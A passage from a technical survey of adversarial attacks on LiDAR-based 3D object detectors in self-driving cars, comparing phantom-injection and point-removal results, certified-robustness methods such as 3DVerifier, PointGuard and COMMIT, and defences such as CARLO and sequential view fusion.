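The 60-degree attack is the milder of the two removal attacks in the table because it leaves a tenth of the points in place, and the better detectors can still find many vehicles from those. The 20-degree attack deletes every point in the slice, and more accurate detectors then do hardly any better than less accurate ones.

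Average precision, the usual accuracy measure, barely reflects the phantoms. MSF-8f detected more than half of them, yet its average precision fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, because one false car per scan has little effect among so many correct detections. A stricter confidence cut-off would not remove all the phantom detections, because for most detectors at least a fifth of them scored above 0.7. PHiM was an exception, with scores mostly below 0.4 for phantoms that kept pace with the car.

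LoGoNet, the one detector that also uses cameras, did no better. The phantom didn't appear in the camera images, but LoGoNet reported it 37% of the time, as often as the LiDAR-only DSVT. It also missed every vehicle in the 20-degree setting. LoGoNet uses the images to enrich its LiDAR features and doesn't check whether the two sensors agree. The tests didn't include a LiDAR-only version of LoGoNet, so they don't show how much the cameras helped, if at all.

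### Is accuracy really the cause?

Combining several scans seems to affect how easily a detector is fooled more than its accuracy does. The four detectors that combine scans reported the most phantoms. CenterPoint-4f is less accurate than DSVT but reported 45% of the phantoms, against 37% for DSVT. Among the five detectors that use a single scan, accuracy ranges from 65.7 to 74.0, but the share of phantoms reported ranges only from 32% to 37%.

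The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of CenterPoint, one using a single scan and the other four. The four-scan version had a higher phantom rate (45% versus 32%) but missed fewer vehicles in the 60-degree setting (59% versus 77%). This makes sense because merging four scans gives the detector more false points on a phantom, but also more real points on a partly erased car.

Even so, these detectors rely mostly on the current scan, so their memory of earlier scans gives little protection during an attack and does little harm after it ends. CenterPoint-4f missed the vehicle about 47% of the time when the 40-degree removal attack had affected only the current scan, and about 90% of the time once it had affected all four scans. When the next clean scan arrived, the rate dropped to about 15%, although the other three scans were still corrupted. PTT recovered just as quickly with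 31 of the 32 scans in its memory corrupted.

The scoring may also produce part of the pattern. ATLAS counts a detection only if the predicted box overlaps the target box by at least 0.7. Suppose two detectors find the same object, one with an overlap of 0.75 and the other with 0.65. ATLAS counts only the more precise detector as fooled if the object is a phantom, and only the less precise one if it is a real car that an attack is meant to hide. More precise boxes would therefore create the same trade-off even if all the detectors found the same objects. A companion dataset, *ATLAS-nuScenes*, requires an overlap of only 0.3, which should reduce this problem, but it comes without detector results.

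Zhang, Panse and colleagues don't mention excluding vehicles that a detector misses even without an attack. If they included those vehicles, the removal results make the weaker detectors look more vulnerable than they are.

### Training on pasted objects

Zhang, Panse and colleagues trace the phantom problem to a common training method called ground-truth sampling, which copies the points of labelled objects from some training scans and pastes them into others to give the network more examples. According to *Real3D-Aug* (2022), the standard version inserts each object unchanged and removes it only if it collides with another, without checking which of its points a LiDAR could see from the new position. A pasted car may therefore have points behind a wall, and the training still rewards the network for detecting it. An injection attack also adds car-shaped points to a scan where no car exists,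 so a network trained this way may have learned to detect such points as a car.

The resemblance to standard pasting is closer in ATLAS than it would be on the road, because ATLAS also builds its phantoms from recorded cars. However, unlike standard pasting, ATLAS models occlusion.

The team considered one other explanation, which was that false points might enter a detector's memory and distort its later detections. To separate the two, they built Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT) and added it to PHiM, which processes each turn of the LiDAR in slices. LOT turns each slice into a map $X_k$ of which areas are occupied, and updates a running summary $h_k$ of the slices so far:

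$$h_k = A\,h_{k-1} + B(X_k)$$

Training determines $A$ and $B$. From $h_k$, LOT forecasts the occupancy of the next slice, then averages the forecast with what the sensor records there. It discards low-confidence cells before the detector runs. Because LOT's memory covers only the slices of one scan, errors can't build up from scan to scan.

LOT slightly lowered the success rate of removal attacks in all six settings. The largest drop was from 87% to 82%, with the 60-degree slice. Injection attacks became more successful in five of the six settings, and in the other their success rate fell by less than a percentage point. The average change across all six was an increase of 2.4 points, and the largest increase was from 24% to 30%. Zhang, Panse and colleagues argue that errors over time can't explain the increase in injection success, so it supports the idea that pasting is the cause.

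This is weak evidence, because ruling out one explanation confirms the other only if there are no others. LOT also raised PHiM's normal accuracy from 49.0 to 54.3 (both scores are low because both versions used a twentieth of the training data), and a detector that finds more real cars might also accept more false ones, however it was trained. More importantly, the experiment changed the detector's memory, not its training data. A direct test would train the same detector with and without pasted objects and run both on ATLAS, but Zhang, Panse and colleagues report no detector trained without pasting.

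The closest comparison comes from work on accuracy, not security. In *Real-Aug*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained CenterPoint on nuScenes with and without pasting. Pasting made the detector find more of the real bicycles but also report more bicycles that did not exist, which fits the ATLAS explanation. However, pasting increased the share of cells containing bicycles 19-fold and the share containing cars by only 1%, since cars were already common. ATLAS uses only phantom vehicles, so the effect on bicycles may be weak evidence about them.

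Zhan and colleagues also took a CenterPoint trained without pasted objects and tested it on scans that contained them, counting the pasted objects as real. Its average precision fell to 74% of its normal level. Perhaps a detector that has never seen pasted objects is less likely to detect them, but the drop could also be because the pasted scans were more crowded and had an unusual mix of objects.

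Some developers already worry about pasting for other reasons. *Group Regression for Query Based Object Detection and Tracking* (2023) describes switching it off for the last five of 40 passes through the training data, in case unnatural placement harms the model. It would be useful to test a detector trained this way on ATLAS.

### Newer designs against white-box attacks

ATLAS tests what a laser can do to the scan. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026), Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues tested attacks that edit the points more precisely. They compared two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with the newer PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D.

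Three of the five attacks add, shift or delete points to lower the detector's confidence, which combines the class probability with the estimated overlap of the box:

$$\text{confidence} = \sqrt{P_{\text{class}} \times \text{IoU}}$$

A fourth attack weakens the internal features that contribute most to detection and strengthens the others. All four are white-box attacks. The fifth is LiDAttack, the black-box method that adds a small object near the target. The table shows the share of average precision for cars that each detector lost on nuScenes.

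| Detector | Cell type | Normal accuracy | Points added | Points shifted | Points deleted | Features attacked | LiDAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older) | Columns | 35.9 | 85% | 10% | 26% | 9% | 0% |
| CenterPoint (older) | 3D boxes | 58.0 | 4% | 66% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| PillarNeSt (newer) | Columns | 66.9 | 32% | 20% | 25% | 8% | 0% |
| FocalFormer3D (newer) | 3D boxes | 70.5 | 8% | 39% | 21% | 18% | 0% |

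Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors, and the averages support this. Across the four white-box attacks, the two newer detectors lost less of their precision than the two older ones for cars (21% versus 29%), but more for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists (42% versus 36%).

The type of cell a detector divides space into mattered more than the detector's age. Adding points did the most damage to detectors that use columns, and shifting points did the most damage to those that use 3D boxes. On Waymo scans, which are denser, shifted points made CenterPoint lose 91% of its precision for cars and FocalFormer3D 89%, compared with 19% for PillarNeSt and 9% for PointPillars. FocalFormer3D was designed to miss fewer objects, but it missed many when points were shifted.

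Even this pattern depends on the attack. In 2022, Zhang, Hou and Yuan found that PointPillars was the weakest of their eight detectors against shifted points, keeping only 7% of its average precision. They traced this to its use of each point's distance from the middle of its column and from the average position of the points there. A version without those distances kept 64%. Chandorkar and colleagues used a different attack and found PointPillars the most resistant. They also chose their attacks so that at least one would suit each detector, so it is unsurprising that every detector did badly against at least one of them.

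Both 2026 studies conclude that high accuracy on normal scans doesn't guarantee robustness, but they seem to disagree about black-box attacks. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that detectors strongly resist such attacks, because LiDAttack typically reduced the detectors' precision by less than 2.6%. The attacks in ATLAS are also black-box, yet the 20-degree attack hid nearly every target. An attacker who can erase all of a car's points doesn't need to know anything about the detector, whereas LiDAttack can only add a small cluster of points. Chandorkar and colleagues did not try to create phantom cars at particular places, so they did not test the ATLAS finding that better detectors report more of them.

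## Can it be proved that a point-cloud model will not be fooled?

An attack can prove that a model can be fooled, but its failure proves very little, because a better search might have succeeded. *Hi-ALPS* (2025), which grades six LiDAR detectors by the strength of attack they withstand, points out that an attack may succeed because the detector is weak or because the attack is unusually good.

Testing every possible change to a point cloud is impossible because even a single point can move to infinitely many places. Verification methods instead calculate limits on the model's output that hold for all allowed changes. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) built 3DVerifier, a verification method for point-cloud classifiers. Given a trained network and one object, it calculates how far the object's points can move with the label guaranteed to stay the same.

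### The certified bound

Suppose a classifier gives the point cloud $P_0$ its correct label $c$. The label is safe against changes of size $\varepsilon$ if

$$\min_{P}\ \left[\,y_c(P) - y_t(P)\,\right] > 0 \quad \text{for every other class } t, \qquad \lVert p_i - p_{0,i} \rVert \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every point } i$$

Here $y_c$ and $y_t$ are the network's scores for the two classes. The certified bound is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the method can prove this. All the points may move at once, each in its own direction. Most of the results below use the version in which $\varepsilon$ limits the change in each coordinate.

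Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so exact methods are too slow for large networks. 3DVerifier instead calculates a lower bound on the minimum. A positive bound proves that the label is safe, while a negative one may mean either that the network is vulnerable or that the bound is too low. 3DVerifier starts at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and adjusts it in up to ten steps to find the largest value it can prove safe. The smallest perturbation that fools the network therefore lies between this certified value and the smallest known successful attack.

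### Carrying bounds through a network

Mu and colleagues explain the calculation with a tiny network. Its two inputs are $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$, and each may change by up to 1. The first layer computes $a = p_1 + p_2$, which ranges from −1 to 3, and $b = p_2 - p_1$, which ranges from −3 to 1. The next layer replaces negative values with zero (ReLU), and the layer after that adds the two results to get $s$.

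The simplest method passes only the range of each value from one layer to the next. After ReLU, $a$ contributes at most 3 and $b$ at most 1, so the method gives $s$ an upper bound of 4. But $a$ and $b$ cannot reach their highest values together, because one needs a large $p_1$ and the other a small one, so the true maximum of $s$ is lower, at 3.

Linear bounds keep track of this connection. ReLU has a bend at zero, so the method draws a straight line above it:

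$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) \le 0.75a + 0.75, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(b) \le 0.25b + 0.75$$

Adding these and substituting the inputs gives $s \le 0.5p_1 + p_2 + 1.5$. Some of the effect of $p_1$ has cancelled out, and the upper bound has fallen from 4 to 3.5. The true maximum is lower still, and each further bend in the network can widen the gap.

### Multiplying two uncertain quantities

An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, so its output is easy to bound. PointNet's alignment step is harder to bound because it multiplies every point by a matrix that a side network computes from the whole cloud. If an attacker moves the points, the matrix changes too. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced an earlier verifier, 3DCertify, which worked only on versions of PointNet without this step.

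The product of two variables forms a saddle-shaped surface, and 3DVerifier places one flat plane below it and another above. If $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, then

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \ \le\ xy\ \le\ u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$$

$x - l_x$ and $y - l_y$ are never negative, so their product isn't either, and multiplying it out gives the lower bound. The upper bound follows in the same way from $x - l_x$ and $u_y - y$.

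For example, let $x$ be between 1 and 2, and $y$ between 3 and 4. The bounds become

$$3x + y - 3 \ \le\ xy\ \le\ 4x + y - 4$$

At $x = 1.5$ and $y = 3.5$, the lower bound is 4.5 + 3.5 − 3 = 5.0 and the upper bound is 6 + 3.5 − 4 = 5.5. The true product, 5.25, lies halfway between them.

The bounds are looser at some corners. At $x = 2$ and $y = 4$ the product is 8, but the lower bound is 7. This gap of 1 is the largest, and it equals the width of one range times the width of the other, so making both ranges ten times as wide would make the gap a hundred times as large. That is one reason the method can prove much more about small changes than about large ones.

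### Forward and backward propagation

In most layers, 3DVerifier works backward. To bound a value deep in the network, it writes the value as a linear function of the layer before, replaces that layer with its own bounds, and continues until only the input coordinates remain. The highest value is then easy to find. For a bound with coefficients $A$ and constant $B$, it is

$$A \cdot P_0 + B + \varepsilon \lVert A \rVert_1$$

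where $\lVert A \rVert_1$ is the sum of the coefficients' sizes. In the tiny network, this gives 0.5 + 1.5 + 1 × (0.5 + 1) = 3.5, as before.

Going backward through a multiplication would take a lot of computation, because the calculation would have to trace both factors back to the input again for every later value. 3DVerifier therefore works forward at this step. By the time it reaches the multiplication, it already has linear bounds on both factors in terms of the input. It uses the two planes to combine these into bounds on the product, also in terms of the input, and stores them. When the backward calculation for a later layer reaches the multiplication, it uses the stored bounds instead of tracing the factors again. Mu and colleagues adapted this method from a verifier for transformers, which also multiply quantities that depend on the input.

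The tiny network then multiplies its sums by the original inputs and outputs two scores, which are 1 and −1 when the inputs are unchanged. If the inputs may change by up to 1, the calculated ranges of the two scores overlap, so they don't prove that the label stays the same. If the inputs may change by up to 0.25, the first score is at least 0.375 and the second is at most −0.375, which certifies the label.

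### What 3DVerifier certified

Mu and colleagues tested 100 objects from ModelNet40, first comparing the two verifiers on PointNets without the alignment step. The table gives the average bounds for changes in each coordinate and the average size of the smaller of two attacks. The times are for one step of the search.

| Points, layers, pooling | 3DVerifier bound | 3DCertify bound | Attack | 3DVerifier time | 3DCertify time |
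|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 5, max | 0.0137 | 0.0079 | 0.0222 | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| 64, 9, max | 0.0051 | 0.0036 | 0.0201 | 8 s | 51 s |
| 64, 9, average | 0.0044 | 0.0034 | 0.0166 | 9 s | 92 s |
| 512, 5, max | 0.0108 | 0.0070 | 0.0243 | 8 s | 19 s |
| 512, 9, max (10 objects) | 0.0052 | 0.0030 | 0.0174 | 58 s | 487 s |
| 1,024, 5, max | 0.0135 | 0.0085 | 0.0345 | 14 s | 21 s |

3DVerifier's bounds were about 30% to 75% larger in these tests. It was also faster, but by a factor of about ten at most, while the paper claims "orders of magnitude". On some of the larger networks, 3DCertify stopped after a few objects, so one row covers only ten objects.

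The first two rows show that the certified bound gets looser as the network gets deeper. Going from five layers to nine cut the bound by almost two thirds, yet the attack needed nearly as large a change as before. The deeper network is probably not much easier to fool, but its robustness is harder to prove.

The team then verified PointNets with the alignment step, which no earlier verifier could do. Alignment raised training accuracy from 74% to 81% in 13-layer networks. Verifying PointNets with alignment took about as long as verifying those without it for the same number of points and layers, except on the largest clouds, where one search step took about two minutes.

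The bounds for these full networks are surprisingly large, averaging 0.374 for clouds of 1,024 points with max pooling. If the objects were scaled in the usual way, every coordinate of every point could supposedly change by more than a third of the object's radius. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 attacks of Xiang and colleagues, whose average successful attack on PointNet moved all the points by a combined distance of 0.30, so no single point can have moved farther than that. The networks were different, and Mu and colleagues, who don't explain the jump, may have scaled their objects differently. In one row of their results, the lowest certified bound (0.021) is higher than the smallest successful attack (0.01), which can't happen if both figures cover the same objects and the proofs are right. The comparison with 3DCertify is easier to trust than the figures for full PointNets.

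### Max pooling

PointNet combines its points by taking the maximum of each feature over every point in the cloud, and verification loses a lot of precision at this step. Image networks usually take the maximum of only a few values at a time.

Suppose $x_1$ is between −1 and 0.25, and $x_2$ is between 0 and 1. Earlier verifiers used a constant upper bound, $\max(x_1, x_2) \le 1$, which throws away the connection to the inputs. Lorenz and colleagues calculated a sloping bound instead:

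$$\max(x_1, x_2) \le 0.25 + 0.75\,x_2$$

This is exact when $x_2$ is 1 and much lower than 1 when $x_2$ is small. The calculation becomes too slow with thousands of inputs, so 3DCertify takes the maximum within groups of up to ten, then the maximum of those results, and so on.

With the sloping bound, 3DCertify could certify more of the correctly classified objects against rotations of up to 3 degrees. The share rose from 51% to 67% for clouds of 256 points and from 28% to 37% for clouds of 1,024. It was almost 98% for clouds of 16 points, so denser clouds are still much harder to verify.

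3DVerifier's own rule for max pooling is wrong as printed in the paper. Unless one input is certain to be the largest, the rule uses the input with the highest possible value, here $x_2$, as an upper bound on the maximum. But if $x_1$ is 0.25 and $x_2$ is 0, the maximum is 0.25, which exceeds $x_2$. This could be a mistake in the write-up, since the highest possible value of $x_2$, which is 1, would be a valid bound. If the software follows the printed rule, though, its certified bounds for networks with max pooling could be too large.

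### Rotations, and training for proof

A limit on each point's movement is a poor way to describe a rotation. Turning an object by 60 degrees moves a point at distance 1 from the axis by a full unit, about a hundred times the bounds in the table. But all the points move together, and a single angle determines where they go. 3DCertify takes advantage of this by writing each coordinate as a linear function of the angle $\theta$. For small angles,

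$$x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta \approx x - y\,\theta$$

and the verifier adds a margin that covers the error. It also splits the range of angles into pieces 2 degrees wide and checks each one, so that the error stays tiny.

With 64-point clouds, 3DCertify certified 95.7% of correctly classified objects against any rotation of up to 60 degrees either way around the vertical axis, compared with 54.3% using simple ranges. The number of pieces multiplies with each extra axis, and for rotations of up to 5 degrees around all three axes, 3DCertify certified 58.7%. The same approach covers twisting, tapering and shearing.

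Lorenz and colleagues also tested whether training could make a network easier to certify. They let every coordinate change by 0.01.

| Training (64 points, max pooling) | Accuracy | Share of correct objects certified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.7% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Provable | 77.6% | 91.4% |

Provable training penalises the network when the calculated ranges allow a wrong label. The gain is very large, but accuracy fell by eight percentage points. Multiplying the last two figures shows that roughly 71% of all objects were both correctly labelled and certified.

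### Voting over random subsets

A different kind of guarantee holds wherever the attacker moves the points, as long as the number of changed points stays within a limit. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) provides this guarantee by voting. It classifies many small random subsets of the cloud and returns the most common label. If the attacker has changed only a few points, most subsets contain none of them.

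With $n$ points in the cloud and $k$ in each subset, the label is safe against $r$ modified points if

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} < \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}$$

The left side is the chance that a subset contains at least one modified point. $p_1$ is the share of subsets that vote for the winning label, and $p_2$ is the share that vote for the runner-up. The difference is halved because each vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two votes.

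Liu and colleagues used 2,048 points per object and subsets of 16. If an attacker modifies 30 points, about 21% of subsets contain at least one of them, so the winning label must lead by more than 42 percentage points. A vote of 75% to 25% would be enough. For 69.7% of objects in ModelNet40, PointGuard gave the right label and a proof that modifying 30 points could not change it. An attack with the same 30-point limit reduced an ordinary PointNet's accuracy to zero.

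PointGuard's main competitor was randomised smoothing, which also takes a vote, using many copies of the input with random noise added. It guarantees that the label will stay the same under any change below a certain total distance. It scored 0% in the same test, which was almost inevitable given how Liu and colleagues converted that distance into a number of points. They assumed that each changed point could move across the whole space, a distance of about 3.5. With the amount of noise they used, no practical number of noisy copies could certify a change to even one point. Smoothing also requires a fixed number of points, so it can't cover attacks that add or delete them.

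Both methods estimate the votes from a sample, so a certificate can occasionally be wrong. PointGuard's error probability is at most 1 in 10,000, but a car that classified 20 objects ten times a second would make 10,000 classifications in under a minute. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removed this uncertainty by using a hash function to assign each point to one group. The function turns a point's coordinates into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same coordinates. Suppose 220 of 300 groups vote "car" and 59 vote "van". An added or deleted point affects only one group, so the label stays the same after up to 80 additions or deletions. A modified point can affect both its old group and its new one, so the limit is 40 modifications. With 50 changed points, PointCert certified 79% of ModelNet40 objects, while PointGuard and smoothing certified none.

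More recently, *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) returns to limits on distance. The method groups points by their role in the overall shape instead of at random, and takes a vote over 32 groups. The paper reports certified results up to a total L2 shift of 0.12, while smoothing certified nothing beyond 0.02. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, 0.12 is less than 0.004 per point. The proof also seems to need an extra assumption. Its formulas limit how many points switch groups and don't depend on the classifier, but points that stay in their group have still moved, and a sufficiently sensitive classifier could change its vote as a result.

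### Certifying camera and LiDAR together

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended smoothing to detectors that use both camera and LiDAR. It certified that a detector would still find the car in front if that car turned by up to 30 degrees or stood anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away.

COMMIT adds noise to the image and the point cloud and takes the median of the detector's confidence over many noisy copies. It does this at closely spaced angles, 0.1 degrees apart. To cover the angles in between, it uses a lower percentile $\underline{q}$ in place of the median:

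$$\underline{q} = \Phi(-d), \qquad d^2 = \left(M_x/\sigma_x\right)^2 + \left(M_p/\sigma_p\right)^2$$

$M_x$ and $M_p$ are the most that the image and the point cloud can differ from those at the nearest tested angle, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$ are the amounts of noise added to them, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $M_x/\sigma_x$ is 0.6 and $M_p/\sigma_p$ is 0.8, then $d$ is 1 and $\underline{q}$ is 0.16. The detection is then certified if 84% of the noisy copies at every tested angle score above the cut-off.

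Huang and colleagues ran 62 scenes of each type in the CARLA driving simulator. A detection needed a confidence of at least 0.8, and a predicted box needed an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true box. The table gives the share of scenes certified for the widest ranges.

| Detector | Sensors | Rotation: detected | Rotation: box accurate | Distance: detected | Distance: box accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
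| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They conclude that fusion is more robust than a single sensor. The table supports this for CLOCs on three of the four measures, but the camera-only detector beat it on the fourth. FocalsConv went from the best result to tied for worst when the distance changed. SECOND's zeros for detection partly reflect the high confidence cut-off. With rotation limits of 20 degrees or less, its boxes were certified as accurate in every scene, even though its confidence was below the cut-off.

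These certificates hold with 95% confidence and rely on an assumption, checked by experiment, about how smoothly the sensor data change between tested angles. They cover only an ordinary car in an ordinary position, not one with a strange object on its roof.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies against an attacker who can change a limited number of pixels, by any amount, in both the camera image and a LiDAR depth image. Like PointGuard, it votes over random subsets of the input, but it sets the subset size separately for each sensor. Taking fewer pixels from the sensor that the attacker can change more helped. The task was to mark which parts of the image are road, so a certificate doesn't cover whether a detector will find a pedestrian.

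### How far the guarantees reach

The certified distances are small compared with how far physical attacks can move points. For a car whose farthest point is 2.5 metres from its centre, a bound of 0.0135 is a little over 3 centimetres. Spoofing can move a point by many metres. Even Cao and colleagues' adversarial traffic cone, whose surface moved by at most 2 centimetres along each axis, would exceed the bound. On a cone 70 centimetres tall, 2 centimetres is more than 5% of the distance from the centre to the farthest point, and the bound covers only 1.35%.

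Guarantees that limit the number of changed points suit spoofing better, because they hold wherever a false point lands. On dense clouds, PointCert tolerates 50 changed points, close to the 60 or so used in early phantom attacks. But a distant car may return only 50 points in total. With subsets of 16, 54% would contain at least one of two modified points, so PointGuard couldn't certify the label even if the vote were unanimous. Removal attacks that erase over 90% of an object's points far exceed all of these limits.

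Both kinds of guarantee have difficulty with adversarial objects. Changing an object's surface moves nearly every point on it, which is too many for methods that limit how many points change, and often moves them too far for methods that limit how far points move.

Most of the proofs are also about classifiers, which receive one object already separated from its surroundings. A certificate that a cluster of points will keep the label "car" doesn't rule out a phantom on an empty stretch of road, where there was no object to certify. To rule out phantoms, a proof would have to cover every box that a detector could propose. COMMIT certifies detectors, but only for whether they find one real vehicle. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that studies verifying vehicle controllers with LiDAR input have used simple networks with a few hidden layers, far smaller than the detectors that attackers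 target.

Each certificate applies to one recorded input, so every new scan needs its own proof. 3DVerifier takes about 20 minutes (ten steps of two minutes each) to certify one object of 1,024 points in a full PointNet, while a LiDAR typically produces ten scans a second. COMMIT runs the detector 600,000 times to certify one scene against rotation. Developers could use either method to compare networks before release, but not to check a car's scans as it drives.

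## Which defences work, and against which attacks?

Because proofs cover only small changes to one input at a time, the evidence for most point cloud defences comes from experiments. Each defence assumes something about the attack, for example that false points stick out from a surface or that a phantom object appears without warning. Testing a defence against existing attacks shows only that it stops attackers who don't know about it. An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker knows the defence and tries to get past it.

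### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training puts attacked examples into the training data. It looks for network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\sigma \in \mathcal{S}} L(x+\sigma, y, \theta)\right]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem from Mądry and colleagues' formula, with $\sigma$ as the change to the input. The outer part adjusts the network to lower the resulting loss. The network learns to resist the kinds of change in $\mathcal{S}$ but may not resist others.

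*Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2021) combined adversarial training with puzzles that a computer can make from unlabelled data. The most useful was a 3D jigsaw. The computer cuts a point cloud into 27 or 64 cubes and shuffles them, and the network learns to identify which cube each point came from. The network then goes through adversarial training to classify objects.

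The main test used ModelNet40 objects with coordinates scaled to the range −1 to 1, and a white-box attack that could move every coordinate by 0.05. The table shows the share of attacked objects each network labelled correctly. PCT is a transformer.

| Training | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial | 37.9% | 62.0% | 49.1% |
| Jigsaw, then adversarial | 52.1% | 67.4% | 51.3% |
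| Several networks combined | 53.5% | 69.4% | 57.9% |

With the jigsaw, normal accuracy fell only from 88.7% to 88.2% for PointNet and from 91.5% to 90.0% for DGCNN. Adversarial training has no separate cleaning step for an adaptive attacker to get around, and the test attack was much stronger than the training attack, with 200 steps instead of 7.

Sun and colleagues think the jigsaw task helps because it teaches the network local shapes, which limits how far the effect of a moved point can spread. Accuracy under attack was lower on ScanObjectNN's real indoor scans, where the best combination correctly labelled 42.6% of attacked objects and 79.1% of unaltered ones.

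### Cleaning the input

Another approach is to undo the attack before the points reach the classifier. Statistical outlier removal deletes points that are unusually far from their nearest neighbours. IF-Defense uses a second network, trained on unaltered shapes, to rebuild the whole surface.

*Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared such methods under one protocol, with 11 attacks on eight classifiers. The attacker developed every attack on a separately trained PointNet and didn't know the defence. The team also tried hybrid training, a form of adversarial training that uses added, deleted and shifted points. Their combined defence used outlier removal, surface rebuilding and hybrid training.

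| Defence | Average accuracy, all attacks and classifiers | PointNet, projected gradient descent | PointNet, L3A attack | PointNet, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 34.3% | 45.4% | 87.6% |
| Outlier removal | 75.2% | 42.1% | 63.7% | 87.0% |
| IF-Defense | 78.4% | 44.9% | 68.8% | 85.3% |
| Hybrid training | 79.4% | 80.2% | 50.3% | 88.6% |
| Combined | 83.5% | 76.7% | 75.0% | 87.4% |

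Hybrid training made PointNet very resistant to projected gradient descent, an attack used in that training, but did little against L3A, which shifts points in a different way. Cleaning helped more against L3A. Combining hybrid training with cleaning protected against both attacks, and lowered accuracy on unattacked point clouds by an average of 1.6 percentage points across the eight classifiers.

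The averages aren't reliable evidence that hybrid training works better than IF-Defense. For four of the eight classifiers, the two defences have published results that are identical to two decimal places under two of the attacks, which looks like a copying error.

The attacks were also fairly weak, since several hardly work on networks other than their target. DGCNN was still 68% accurate on average with no defence. In 2026, Tang, Liu and colleagues' CoSA, also built on PointNet, fooled DGCNN 55% of the time with a slightly larger limit on point movement. The benchmark's protocol also excludes adaptive attacks. This is a serious gap for input cleaning, because Sun and colleagues warned in 2021 that some point-cloud defences only hide the gradients and fail against attackers who can approximate them.

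### Do laser beams pass through the car?

A solid car blocks laser beams. A phantom car made of 60 false points can have a normal shape, but most beams pass through it to the road behind. Sun and colleagues built two defences on this difference in their 2020 study of spoofing.

The first, CARLO, checks each box that the detector reports. It takes all the points in the directions that the box covers and calculates

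$$g = \frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{points in front of, inside and behind the box}}$$

Suppose 300 beams point towards a box. If a real car stops 285 of them and the rest pass through its windows, $g$ is 0.05. If the box contains 60 false points and the other 240 beams reach the road behind it, $g$ is 0.8. When $g$ is not clearly high or low, CARLO runs a slower check. It divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and calculates the share of cells that beams have crossed. Beams should not reach most of a real car's interior.

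The second defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector itself. In the front view, as seen from the LiDAR, a half-hidden car appears beside the van that hides it, so a network can learn that the two are connected. SVF first runs a network on this view to estimate how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle. The 3D detector then receives these estimates along with the points.

| | No defence | CARLO | SVF |
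|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attack success | about 80% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| Attack success with the most false points | over 95% | under 9.5% | under 4.5% |
| PointPillars, normal precision | 76.9 | 78.6 | 74.1 |
| PointRCNN, normal precision | 78.6 | 78.6 | 76.6 |

CARLO slightly improved PointPillars because it also removed ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed detected as a car.

Adversarial training, which added fake cars to the training scans, worked much less well. It lowered the attack's success rate against PointPillars only from 83.6% to 70.1%, and made the detector over 10% worse at finding the hardest real cars. This makes sense because a real car partly hidden behind something can produce the same few points as a fake car with nothing in front of it.

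Sun and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks. Against CARLO, they tried to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less empty space. Against SVF, they tried to raise the front-view estimates. Both attacks failed, but the attacker could only rotate a fixed pattern and move it nearer or farther, so these were weak tests of the defences.

In 2021, Hallyburton and colleagues' frustum attack nearly always evaded the CARLO defence. If the false points are behind a real car, the car blocks the LiDAR beams that would have revealed the empty space around those points.

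CARLO also did badly on another dataset. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested it on nuScenes, where it flagged 48% to 54% of attacked scans but also 47% to 48% of clean ones, which is hardly better than chance. Two of the four researchers had helped create CARLO, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. One possible cause is that nuScenes scans contain far fewer points than KITTI scans, which makes real cars look less solid. Another is that *ADoPT* counted whole scans instead of objects. A check that wrongly rejects 3% of objects would flag 46% of scans that contain 20 objects.

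Both defences assume that an attacker can add at most 200 points. Sun and colleagues accept that about 1,500 well-placed points would be indistinguishable from a real car. By 2023, Sato and colleagues had added far more than 1,500 points on a VLP-16, so the 200-point limit no longer holds for older sensors with predictable timing.

### Does the object cast a shadow?

Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, check the ground behind an object instead. The empty shadow that a real object leaves there has length

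$$l = d\,\frac{h}{H-h}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object's far side, $h$ is its height, and $H$ is the height of the LiDAR. If the LiDAR is 2 metres above the road, a car 1.5 metres tall with its far side 8 metres away casts a shadow 24 metres long.

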